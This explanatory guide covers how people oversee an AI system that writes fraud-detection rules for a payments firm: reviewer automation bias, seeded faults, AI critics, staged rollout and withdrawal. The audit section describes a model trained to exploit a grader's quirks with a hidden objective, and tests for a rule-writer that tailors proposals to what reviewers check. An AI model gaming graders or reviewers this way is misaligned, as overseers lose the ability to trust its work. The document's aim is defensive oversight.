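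2. If nothing changes, stage the event that the rule was written for. Check whether the rule detects it, and whether another rule would detect it anyway.
3. If several rules seem removable, test them as a group too, since each may look unnecessary only because the others are there.
4. Record the result, and keep the deleted rule and its history so that the firm can restore it.

For an exception, "without the rule" means that the firm starts flagging those payments again. Since staff stopped checking them when the exception took effect, the owner should have staff investigate a random sample of them before deciding. If the owner has left and nobody can explain the exception, the firm should remove it unless someone can show that it still does more good than harm. The firm should be more cautious with an unexplained blocking rule, and keep it until staff have staged the attack the rule appears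 meant to stop.

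## Measuring whether reviewers catch bad rules, and what a second AI adds

Backtests, budgets and records help only if the reviewer notices what they reveal. People who supervise automated systems sometimes accept advice they would have rejected on their own, which psychologists call automation bias. At worst, they approve proposals without examining them enough to find their faults. The Snort study couldn't show how many faults its ten specialists missed, because measuring that requires someone to plant mistakes on purpose.

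### Microsoft's trial with planted mistakes

Microsoft ran such a test on an AI agent that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 professional security analysts each judged 25 real emails. A control group of 52 worked without AI. Another 56 saw the agent's verdict on every email, with a short explanation. The other 59 received the emails sorted by the agent, with likely threats first, but didn't know an AI was involved.

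The agent had classified all the original emails correctly, so Microsoft planted errors. Each queue included one malicious email labeled "not malicious" and one harmless email labeled "malicious", each with a plausible explanation. Microsoft told the analysts who saw the agent's verdicts that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw it and judged the email wrongly | Control group, judging the same kind of email wrongly |
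|---|---|---|
| Wrongly "not malicious" | 46% | 17% |
| Wrongly "malicious" | 54% | 48% |
| Correctly "not malicious" | 14% | 35% |
| Correctly "malicious" | 12% | 18% |

The verdicts made a clear difference only when the agent called an email safe. Analysts who saw a correct "safe" verdict raised far fewer false alarms, but nearly half of those who saw a wrong one let the malicious email through.

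Wrong "malicious" verdicts made no statistically significant difference to how often analysts made mistakes, and Bono concludes that analysts did not accept these verdicts without checking. But each analyst saw only one such email, so the true effect could be anything from about 13 percentage points fewer mistakes to 25 points more. The order of the emails may also explain part of the result for "safe" verdicts, because the agent's queue put the wrongly cleared email in a long run of harmless ones, while the control group saw its emails in random order.

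Bono argues that people don't need to recheck the emails the agent calls safe, because they mostly agree with the agent and their time is better spent on likely threats. Microsoft's product already closes reports of those emails without an analyst.

The trial's figures give an idea of the downside of this. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 120 are malicious, and the agent has 80% precision and recall, as Microsoft simulated in the trial. The agent calls 120 emails malicious, 96 of them correctly, and clears 880, including 24 malicious ones. Analysts who check only the "malicious" verdicts confirm 88% of the 96, so they catch about 84 of the 120 malicious emails (70%). If they also check the 880 cleared emails, they catch about 13 more (81% in total) but raise about 120 more false alarms.

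Reading 68 emails to find each extra malicious one may not be worth an analyst's time. But closing the reports automatically removes the people who could notice this kind of mistake, such as when a new trick gets a whole class of malicious emails cleared. A firm that does this also assumes its analysts can't do better, although the control group missed only 17% of the same kind of email without seeing a verdict. A firm could have analysts check a random sample of cleared emails with the verdict hidden.

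An exception rule in effect marks every event that matches it as safe, so reviewers may accept bad exceptions as readily as the analysts accepted wrong "safe" verdicts. This is an inference, because the trial tested verdicts on single emails, not rules. Someone reviewing a rule has more information, including a statement of purpose and a change set, but missing a fault can also do more harm.

### Which people miss which errors

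Other experiments have had mixed results. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), which the International AI Safety Report 2026 cites, 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures and knew which were wrong.

Workers caught 82% of the mistakes that looked like typing errors, such as two swapped digits. They caught only 31% of the mistakes in which the figure was in the report but didn't fit the written definition of what to count. A rule that serves the wrong objective is more like the second kind of mistake, since its text may be flawless.

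Among the workers who had answered an earlier survey about AI, those who viewed AI favourably missed more errors. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no clear difference.

Beck and colleagues also required half the workers to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. These workers rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66% for the others). Still, a firm worried mainly about bad exceptions should avoid a form that requires a written reason to reject but only a click to approve. The form could require a sentence for either decision, such as one describing the most harmful payment the reviewer thinks the rule would release.

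Experts may be less prone to automation bias on familiar work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared studies that disagreed about the bias. Many of the studies that found it used online workers with no stake in the task, while studies of experts doing realistic work found weaker evidence of it or none. But Microsoft's analysts were also professionals doing a familiar kind of task, so expertise doesn't always prevent it.

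*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%.

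The cadets' training may explain the difference, but they were also better at the task, with 77% correct in practice rounds against 52% for the public. The public took the test three years before the cadets, when people had less experience of AI. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. A reviewer who rejects everything will never approve a bad rule, so a test of reviewers should count the good rules they reject as well as the bad ones they approve.

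### How approval becomes a habit

AI coding agents provide recent evidence on routine approval because they often ask for permission, for example before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that people examine a plan for a whole piece of work more closely than a stream of small requests.

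Anthropic also studied 1,053 paid software testers by replacing one approval request during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about damage than ordinary users would. Anthropic was also making the case for a product that replaces human approval with an AI check.

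People may not realise how little they check. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of the software practitioners surveyed believed they read permission requests carefully. One participant said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests".

Reviewers who are careful in one part of the job may not be careful in another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the AI's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so warning reviewers about past failures may not be enough. A reviewer of detection rules could likewise read every condition closely but accept the backtest without asking who ran it.

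Reviewers' habits can also change over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code in public software projects. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews requesting changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last.

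In the same projects, approval of human-written code fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the AI-written code may have improved, which would make it reasonable to approve more of it with fewer comments. Yu and colleagues can't rule this out because they didn't measure the code's quality directly.

### Thirty hours of review a week

Some rubber-stamping is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the payments firm's rule-writer submits 40 proposals a week, and it takes 45 minutes to read each one against the statement of purpose, examine its change set and check the backtest:

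40 × 45 minutes = 30 hours

If the firm's only reviewer has 15 hours a week for this work, they can fully review 20 proposals. Either the backlog then grows by 20 a week, or the reviewer cuts each review to about 22 minutes, which lowers the standard without anyone deciding to.

Software can reject some drafts before a person sees them, including duplicates, rules that name nonexistent fields, and exceptions that exceed the budget for lost recall. If it rejects 12 of the 40, the other 28 still take 21 hours to review. The firm must then find more reviewers or limit the number of the rule-writer's proposals that reach a person to 20 a week. Staff should decide which proposals to review first, because ranking them by the number of false alarms removed would put the broadest exceptions at the top.

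Reviewers should also spread their hours across the week. Airport screeners, who look for weapons in X-ray images of bags, commonly change position about every 20 minutes. Reviewing rules is a different task, and nobody has established the best session length for it, but the falling refusal rate in Anthropic's test is a reason not to do all 20 reviews in one session.

### Planting faults in the queue

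A seeded fault is a proposal with a known defect that someone places in the review queue to measure how often reviewers catch it. Airports have used the same idea for decades, calling it threat image projection. The X-ray software inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. If the screener presses the alarm button, the software reveals that the threat was artificial; otherwise, it records a miss. The US Transportation Security Administration's *Threat Image Projection* describes using the results to evaluate individual officers and plan their training.

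The images also give screeners practice at finding something that is otherwise very rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* summarises experiments in which people found a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. Reviewers of detection rules may likewise miss a larger share of bad rules if nearly every proposal is sound.

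In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners' scores on these images predicted how well they caught real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle past them, which is good evidence that planted faults can measure a useful skill.

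But a screener needed about 100 planted images for a score with a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflects real differences and 30% reflects chance. A standard formula estimates how reliability grows when a test becomes *k* times as long:

New reliability = *k* × old reliability ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × old reliability)

By this formula, a reliability of 0.8 would take about 170 images, and 0.9 about 390. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a score affects someone's job. The exact numbers won't carry over to rule review. If the payments firm planted perhaps two faults a week, it would need about a year to reach 100 per reviewer, so it should use early results to improve the process, not to rank its staff.

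Suppose reviewers catch 14 of the first 20 seeded faults, or 70%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. If two of the firm's 40 weekly proposals have a real fault that is about as hard to catch, reviewers would approve about 31 faulty rules a year at a catch rate of 70%, about 56 at 46%, and about 12 at 88%. The firm would need about 80 seeded faults to measure the rate to within 10 percentage points.

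The overall rate can also hide the most important failures. For example, reviewers might catch all ten seeded faults that involve a wrong field name or a contradictory description, but only four of ten exceptions that serve the wrong objective. The firm should report each type separately, even though four out of ten is a very rough estimate (the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%).

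The seeded proposals must look like real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images. After adjusting for how they had chosen the images, the researchers found that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners who recognise such images as planted can score well without being good at finding real weapons.

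For rules, the simplest method is to take a sound proposal from the rule-writer and change one thing. For example:

- Move an exception above the stolen-card rule, so that it also releases payments with stolen cards.
- Replace "the card has been on the account for a year" with "the account is a year old".
- Split an exception that would break the loss budget into several that each look acceptable.
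- Add a condition that matches no past payment but that a thief could meet tomorrow.

Someone other than the reviewer and the rule-writer should make the change and rerun the backtest, so that the proposal's figures match its text. Reviewers should know that seeded faults exist, but not when they will appear. The release software must identify each one and block it from production, whatever the reviewer decides. Afterwards, the reviewer should learn what the fault was. To measure unnecessary rejections, the firm can also have experts confirm in advance that a sample of proposals is sound, then record how many of them the reviewers reject.

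### Approval rates and review times

Firms often track approval rates and review times because the software records both automatically. Neither measures how many faults reviewers find. If 10 of 200 proposals are faulty, a reviewer who rejects exactly those 10 has the same 95% approval rate as one who skims the queue and rejects 10 sound ones.

Someone who approves a complicated exception in 40 seconds hasn't examined its change set, but a long review is much weaker evidence that the reviewer was careful. In the study of greenhouse gas figures, Beck and colleagues found almost no simple correlation between time and accuracy, although slower workers did somewhat better after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Yu and colleagues found that the median time from the submission of AI-written code to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, even as comments declined. Most of the extra time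 was probably waiting, so a firm that measured review time this way might mistake a backlog for careful review.

These numbers are more useful for deciding where to look. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals by one person. A firm could also plant more faults during such runs. It shouldn't set a target for rejections, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting sound proposals.

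### A second person, and a first opinion

If two reviewers each catch 70% of faults independently, together they should catch 91%, because they both miss only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. But two people with the same training may overlook the same things. Suppose nobody at the firm would notice 20% of the faults, and each reviewer independently catches 87.5% of the rest. Each still catches 70% overall, but together they catch only about 79%.

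The firm can find out which case it is in by sending the same seeded faults to both reviewers. The second reviewer mustn't see the first one's verdict, because a reviewer who sees a verdict may simply agree with it. Reviewing all 40 proposals twice would take 60 hours a week, so the firm might reserve double review for broad exceptions and for changes to the rules that protect against its worst losses.

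A cheaper change is to have the reviewer reach a view before reading the AI's rationale. Ziadeh and Knoche cite studies in which people relied on AI more when they saw its recommendation first, and made more accurate decisions when they formed their own hypothesis before consulting it. For a detection rule, the order might be:

1. The reviewer reads the statement of purpose, the condition and examples from the change set.
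2. The reviewer records a provisional verdict and the kind of harmful event the rule is most likely to release.
3. The reviewer opens the rule-writer's explanation and backtest, and records any change of mind with the reason.

Hiding the explanation can't remove all of the AI's influence, because the reviewer still knows that the AI recommends any rule it proposes. It can also lead reviewers to reject good rules. In Microsoft's trial, analysts who didn't see the agent's verdict missed fewer of the planted threats but wrongly flagged 35% of the safe emails, against 14% for those who saw it. Reading the explanation in the third step gives the reviewer a chance to correct such mistakes, and the record shows how often explanations change a verdict from "reject" to "approve". If many of those changes approve rules with seeded faults, the explanations are doing harm.

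### A second AI as reviewer

An AI doesn't get tired after 50 requests and can read all 40 proposals in minutes. In Anthropic's test, an AI check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), while the human testers blocked 143.

| | AI check blocked it | AI check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers after the AI check would have raised the total only from 937 to 943. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the AI blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands the AI missed were probably harder for people to notice too. More attentive reviewers might have raised the total further.

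The 89% doesn't measure how well an AI would catch bad rules at a payments firm. Each planted command was plainly dangerous, while an exception that serves the wrong objective can look sensible until someone examines what it overrides. Anthropic also doesn't report a false alarm rate for the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053.

Research on AI critics, models that look for faults in another model's work, is closer to the task. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise AI-written code. The critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but they also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

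A second AI adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in their 2025 paper, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Using different vendors' models to write and critique the rules may help, but it doesn't make their errors independent.

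A model may also overrate its own work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models such as GPT-4 tended to rate their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. This preference grew stronger when the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better. The study tested models that are now old, and it used summaries rather than detection rules, but a firm has little reason to let a model grade its own rules when it can use another model.

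The critic's inputs and outputs probably matter as much as the choice of model. The critic should receive the statement of purpose, the complete rule set and the change set, but not the rule-writer's explanation or the outside emails and reports behind the proposal. A misleading argument or hidden instruction in that material could influence both models.

The firm can ask the critic for a specific event that the new rules would handle wrongly, rather than whether the rules are good. If the critic names a $45 payment from an old account using a card on the stolen-card list, ordinary software can run that payment through the old and new rules. The reviewer can discard the objection if the decision doesn't change, which filters out many imaginary faults. If the decision does change, a person must still compare it with the statement of purpose and judge whether it is wrong.

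The critic should be able to object to a proposal or send it back, but not approve it. A message that an AI found no problems is another "safe" verdict, and Microsoft's trial suggests it might make the reviewer less careful. The firm could withhold that message until the reviewer has recorded a provisional verdict.

The same seeded faults can test the critic. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 and the critic catches 16, those totals don't show how much the critic adds. The combined total would be 19 if the critic caught five of the six faults that reviewers missed, but 16 if it caught only two of them. The firm should also count the critic's false objections. At five minutes each, 60 a week would take five of the reviewer's 15 hours.

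### Auditing the rule-writer itself

Reviewing rules one at a time may not reveal a pattern in how the AI writes them. An audit examines the AI's behaviour across many tasks, and sometimes its training and internal workings, to find out what objectives it tends to pursue.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested this approach in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from the automated grader used in its training, including by exploiting the grader's supposed quirks. For example, the model had learned that the grader scored recipes higher if they contained chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to its training data and internal parameters found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, did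 not find it.

A firm that rents a rule-writer from a vendor is usually in the fourth team's position. It can ask the vendor for an audit by someone with fuller access, but a clean result would still be limited evidence. Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers gave the same puzzle to AI investigators in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*. Even with good tools, a single investigation found the deliberately planted objective only 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%.

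The payments firm can still run narrower tests on what it cares about without knowing how the model works inside. It could give the rule-writer the same 50 requests twice, in separate sessions and with the same payment data. It would tell the rule-writer in one version that reviewers check only false alarms, and in the other that they also count missed frauds. Both versions would include the firm's full statement of purpose, so the right proposal for each request is the same in both.

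Suppose the proposals lose an average of 1% of the frauds caught when the rule-writer expects a check on missed frauds, and 4% when it doesn't. That would be strong evidence that it adapts to the reviewer instead of the stated purpose. The firm should repeat some requests with identical wording to see how much the results vary by chance. A small difference between the two averages would not rule out other problems, such as a tendency to write persuasive explanations for weak rules.

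Another set of requests can describe cases where the rule-writer should change nothing, for instance because every available exception would let through too much fraud. A rule-writer that always proposes something may have learned that it gets approval only when it proposes a change. The firm should repeat these tests whenever the vendor updates the model, since the new version may behave differently even if the product name stays the same.

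## Limited release, live comparison and withdrawal after approval

A reviewer who catches 70% of faulty rules still approves the other 30%. The damage these rules do depends on how many events they affect before someone notices, and on how quickly the firm can withdraw them. Approval should therefore begin a gradual release. For the payments firm's small-payments exception, the stages might look like this:

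| Stage | What the firm measures | Who can stop the rule | What triggers withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode, one month | Payments the exception would release, frauds among them, processing time | The engineer on duty | 76 or more frauds, any card on the stolen-card list, or slower processing |
| Release of 10% of matching payments, one month | Frauds among the 90% still flagged, errors, complaints | The engineer on duty or anyone who checks payments | 69 or more frauds, or a release the change set did not predict |
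| Full use, with 5% still flagged | Frauds among the 5%, disputes over the rest | The same people | 19 or more frauds in the 5% over four months |
| Re-approval after six months | All the evidence so far | A reviewer who did not approve the rule the first time | Nobody renews it by the expiry date |

The fraud thresholds allow for random variation. The backtest predicts 60 frauds a month among the 3,000 payments that the exception would release. If that prediction is right, the probability of 76 or more in a month is about 3%. The other two fraud thresholds have similar false alarm rates.

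Anyone on the list should be able to stop the exception without approval, because stopping it only brings back the old flags. Restarting it should require a reviewer's approval, and the rule-writer should not be able to move its own rule to the next stage. Stopping a blocking rule is riskier because it lets attacks through. A shipping company in the study by Vermeer and colleagues can instead switch a blocking rule to one that only raises alerts.

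### What shadow mode adds

In shadow mode, the firm runs a rule on live events and records the rule's decisions without acting on them. AWS calls this count mode in its web firewall and recommends it after tests in a separate environment.

Shadow mode suits exceptions well. Staff continue to check the payments that the exception would release, so the firm learns within days how many are fraudulent without losing anything. Shadow mode is less informative for a new blocking rule, because nobody is checking the payments it would newly block.

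AWS explains that count mode usually produces more matches than production, because a rule that only counts a request does not stop later rules from examining it. The firm can avoid this by running the complete old and new rule sets side by side and comparing their final decisions.

Shadow mode also can't show how thieves will respond, because nothing has changed for them. The 10% stage can't show much more, because a thief who splits a purchase into ten payments of $45 would get only about one of them past the old rules, and so has little reason to use the exception. Thieves may adapt only once the exception is in full use, so the firm needs to keep measuring after that.

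### Three updates that passed their checks

Cloudflare, which carries and filters web traffic for other companies, released a faulty firewall rule on 2 July 2019. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) reports that someone approved the change, automated tests passed at 13:37, and the rule went live worldwide at 13:42. Within minutes, Cloudflare had lost 80% of its traffic, and the outage lasted 27 minutes.

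The rule contained a text pattern that could take a very large number of steps to match. A simplified version takes 23 steps on the text "x=x", but 555 if there are 20 x's after the equals sign. The tests used a large collection of web requests to check that the firewall blocked attacks and let harmless requests through, but they did not check how much processing power the rules used.

The rule was in shadow mode and blocked nothing, but the servers still had to run it. Cloudflare released its other software first to a location that only its employees used, then to a few non-paying customers, then to three larger test locations. Firewall rules skipped these steps so that Cloudflare could respond to new attacks within seconds. This change was not an emergency, and releasing it to the employees-only location first would probably have revealed the problem before any customer noticed.

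The security company CrowdStrike made a similar mistake on a larger scale on 19 July 2024. It sent Windows computers an update with new detection patterns, and the computers crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices went down, according to Axios' *CrowdStrike changes internal testing after global outage* (2024).

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of inputs. The definition for this type of pattern listed 21, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. The patterns in every earlier test and release had accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never had to read it. One of the new patterns required a specific value, and the software crashed when it tried to read the missing input. The program that checked new patterns before release had passed this one because it was also written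 to expect 21 inputs.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives three reasons for releasing the update: the tests in March, trust in the checking program, and the success of earlier releases. None of the four earlier releases had used the 21st input, so their success was no evidence about it. Likewise, past payments provide no evidence about an exception with a condition that none of them met.

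Shadow mode would not have helped here either, since the update was meant only to collect information and still crashed computers. Releasing it to a small group of computers first would have limited the damage. CrowdStrike already did this with its main software, but not with pattern updates. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected only the computers that had not yet received it. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of computers were back online.

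The third case is the supplier's rule against an outdated file-sharing protocol, SMB1, which flooded a security provider with alerts. Vermeer and colleagues' interviewees describe only one check on the rule, the supplier's judgement that SMB1 was dangerous, which did not account for legitimate use. The provider copied the rule straight into production. Shadow mode would have exposed the problem if the provider had kept the recorded matches out of the analysts' queue and limited how many the rule could generate. Vermeer and colleagues list tests on real traffic and a cap on repeated alerts among the ways to prevent such floods.

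These cases suggest that a firm should introduce even shadow mode gradually, starting with a small share of its servers. An emergency rule may have to skip some stages, but someone should have to declare the emergency, and the rule should go through the missed checks afterwards.

### Testing the off switch

In 2019, Cloudflare's engineers took five minutes to switch off the firewall after proposing to do so, because their control panel's login system depended on the network that had failed. The ordinary plan for undoing the change was even slower because it required building the complete firewall software twice.

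A later failure began when Cloudflare engineers used the off switch to disable a set of internal test rules on 5 December 2025 (Cloudflare, 2025). They had used the switch before, but never on a rule whose action was to run other rules. Disabling one triggered an error that had gone unnoticed for years in an older version of Cloudflare's software. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. The engineers had been releasing a related change gradually, but the off switch took effect everywhere within seconds.

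Cloudflare has since built a system that releases most configuration changes in steps, monitors the network's health and automatically reverses harmful changes. In April 2026, it held a drill in which more than 200 employees practised using emergency access.

The payments firm can test withdrawal during the 10% stage by switching the exception off for an hour and checking that the flags return. It should also make sure that its staff could check the nearly 3,000 extra payments a month that would follow a withdrawal from full use. If they couldn't, managers would be reluctant to withdraw the exception even with good evidence against it.

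### When nothing crashes

The Cloudflare, CrowdStrike and SMB1 failures were obvious within minutes or hours. An exception that serves the wrong objective may cause no errors. The servers run normally, staff have fewer payments to check and fewer customers complain. A system that reverses changes when the network's health worsens would leave this exception in place, and one that advances rules automatically might release it faster.

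A live comparison group, a random share of events that the firm continues to handle the old way after adopting a rule, can reveal some of these silent failures. If the payments firm keeps flagging 5% of the 3,000 payments that the exception would release each month, staff check 150. They would find about 3 frauds at the expected fraud rate of 2%, and about 6 if the rate doubled.

These numbers are small, so chance matters a lot. Suppose the firm sets an alarm at 7 or more frauds in a month:

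- If the fraud rate is still 2%, the alarm goes off in about 3% of months.
- If the rate has doubled, it goes off in about 39% of months.
- If the rate has tripled, it goes off in about 79% of months.

The firm would therefore probably miss a doubling in any single month. Over four months, it should expect 12 frauds at the old rate and 24 at the doubled rate. An alarm set at 19 frauds would catch the doubling about 87% of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 4%. Applying the monthly alarm four times would catch it almost as often (86%), but the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 13%.

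The firm can use both alarms if it responds to them differently. After seven frauds in one month, staff could investigate a random sample of 600 of that month's released payments, at a cost of $2,400. The firm would end the exception if it found 19 frauds in four months or 19 in that sample.

The group works better against thieves who discover the exception and use it heavily. Suppose 22 thieves each make ten payments of $45 in a month, and the old rules would have flagged all of them. The group would then contain roughly 12 to 14 frauds, and the monthly alarm would go off more than 90% of the time. This works only if the firm chooses individual payments at random. If it chose 5% of accounts instead, there would be about a one in three chance that the group included none of the 22 thieves.

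The choice must also be unpredictable, or thieves could learn which payments to avoid. Staff shouldn't know which flagged payments belong to the group, because they might check those payments less carefully if they knew a reviewer had approved their release.

### The price of waiting and of a larger group

The firm's fullest cost estimate includes $300 of later losses per missed fraud and $3 of friction per honest customer. On that estimate, the exception gains $420 a month, but it loses about $20,000 a month if the number of frauds doubles to 120. If 5% of the payments are still flagged, the loss is about $19,000 a month, or $77,000 over the four months the firm may need to detect the change.

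A group of 20% would contain 600 payments a month, so the firm would have the same 87% chance of detecting the doubling in one month instead of four. By then, it would have lost about $16,000.

Flagging the larger group, a random 20% of the payments, gives up 20% of whatever the exception gains. That is $84 a month on the fullest estimate, or $1,920 a month on the most favourable one, which counts only staff time and the missed payments themselves. If the exception loses money, a larger group reduces the loss. So a firm that is unsure whether an exception is worthwhile has good reason to start with a large group and shrink it later.

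Staff time limits how much a firm can audit. In Deng's simulations on one dataset of online payments, staff had to review 27.0% of payments, including the audits, when the firm audited 5%, 23.2% when it audited 10%, and 37.6% when it audited 30%. The best rate was different in other datasets, so a firm can't assume 10% is best for it.

Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes how Stripe lets through a few payments that it would normally block, to estimate how many are fraudulent. Suppose a model would block 100,000 payments, but a random 5% are let through and 4,000 of those 5,000 prove fraudulent. Each payment let through represents 20 that the model would block, so the model would catch about 80,000 frauds. If another 10,000 frauds scored too low to be blocked, the model's recall (the share of all frauds it catches) is about 80,000 ÷ 90,000, or 89%.

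Manapat then improves on this by sampling more heavily where the model is least certain and weighting each payment by 1 divided by its chance of selection. Suppose 500 of the 3,000 payments in the exception come from recently added cards and include 40 of the 60 frauds. The firm could flag 20% of those 500 and 2% of the other 2,500, which is still 150 payments, and would expect to find 8.4 frauds a month instead of 3. With an alarm at 15 frauds, the chance of detecting a general doubling of fraud within one month rises from 39% to about 70%.

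However, the firm must guess correctly where the fraud will be. If the 60 extra frauds all came from older cards, the group would contain only about one more fraud than usual.

Some blocking rules can't be tested with a comparison group. *Virtual Control Group* (Tocker, 2022), a paper from Meta, notes that such groups let harmful activity into the system, and that regulation or the product's design may rule them out. Tocker instead estimates how many blocked payments were fraudulent from the outcomes of similar payments that went through. On public card data, the best version of this method was off by about 3.3 percentage points on average. That may be accurate enough to show whether a blocking rule is mostly right, but not to distinguish a 2% fraud rate from 4%.

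### Fixing the withdrawal rule in advance

Before releasing an exception, the firm should write down what would trigger its withdrawal. Once the exception is saving staff time, people may find reasons to keep it despite a bad month.

European payment law has a trigger of this kind. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets payment providers skip an extra identity check for some payments if they record fraud at least quarterly. Under its chapter *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, if a provider's fraud rate for a type and size of payment exceeds a set reference rate for two consecutive quarters, the provider must immediately stop using one of these exemptions for those payments. The European Banking Authority notes that providers calculate the rate over a rolling 90 days.

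This leaves little to argue about, but it is slow. If the payments firm copied the two-quarter rule, a doubled fraud rate could cost it about $115,000 before the exception ended.

Withdrawal should also be the default when there is too little recent evidence to support a rule. In Deng's framework, a group of payments goes back to human review if recent audits no longer support automatic approval, even if nobody has shown that fraud has risen. The payments firm could likewise suspend the exception if staff fall behind on checking the comparison group.

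By the six-month re-approval, the 5% group will have provided about 900 checked payments, about 18 of them fraudulent if the fraud rate is still 2%. The 95% confidence interval for the rate would then be about 1.2% to 3.2%. On the fullest cost estimate, the exception starts to cost more than it saves at a fraud rate just above 2%. That is within the interval, so these checks alone won't be enough to decide whether to renew the exception.

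The released payments provide the missing evidence. By then, cardholders will have had time to dispute most frauds from the first two months, about 114 if all are discovered. The reviewer can use the later fraud on those cards to replace the $300 guess with a measured figure.

### Complaints, appeals and incident reports

People outside the firm notice some mistakes that don't appear in its own records. But customers complain about blocked payments sooner than anyone reports a fraud that got through, so a firm that adjusts its rules mainly in response to complaints will tend to loosen them.

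Appeals against flags are better evidence than complaints, because someone examines the facts and reaches a decision, but they are still easy to misread. Suppose a firm flags 1,000 people, 50 appeal and 40 win. At least 4% of the flags were wrong, and the true share could be as high as 99%. If the firm assumes that everyone who didn't appeal was correctly flagged, it will settle on 4%. To estimate the true share, it has to investigate a random sample of the 950 people who didn't appeal.

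A low number of appeals can also mean that people don't know about the decision or can't reach anyone. In the Michigan benefits case, the complaint alleged both. The firm should therefore track how many people received a notice, how many appeals got an answer, and how many succeeded. If appeals against one rule succeed unusually often, the firm should review the cases of everyone the rule flagged, including those who never appealed.

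The firm needs an easy way for people to report missed attacks. The shipping company in Vermeer and colleagues' study has an email inbox where users can report anything odd on their computers or in their mail. Clients of another provider ask whether its rules cover an attack they have seen in the news. When a client asks this, a firm can stage the attack and check whether any exception would let it through.

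### Returning missed cases to the reviewer

The people Vermeer and colleagues interviewed had little feedback on missed attacks and tended to believe they were catching every threat. Reviewers who never hear what happened to the rules they approved will probably become overconfident in the same way.

To prevent this, the payment software should record which exception released each payment. When a payment proves fraudulent, the firm can send the case to the person who approved that exception, with the notes they made at the time. If that person has left, the firm should send the case to the rule's current owner.

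A single fraud doesn't show that the approval was wrong, since the reviewer accepted about 57 frauds a month in full use. The reviewer should get a monthly summary and look closely at cases that differ from what the proposal predicted, such as a $45 payment that led to $2,000 of later fraud. For each one, they record whether the statement of purpose, the change set or the backtest could have revealed the problem. If so, the firm can turn the case into a seeded fault for other reviewers. If not, it can add the case to its staged attacks and test the next exception against it.
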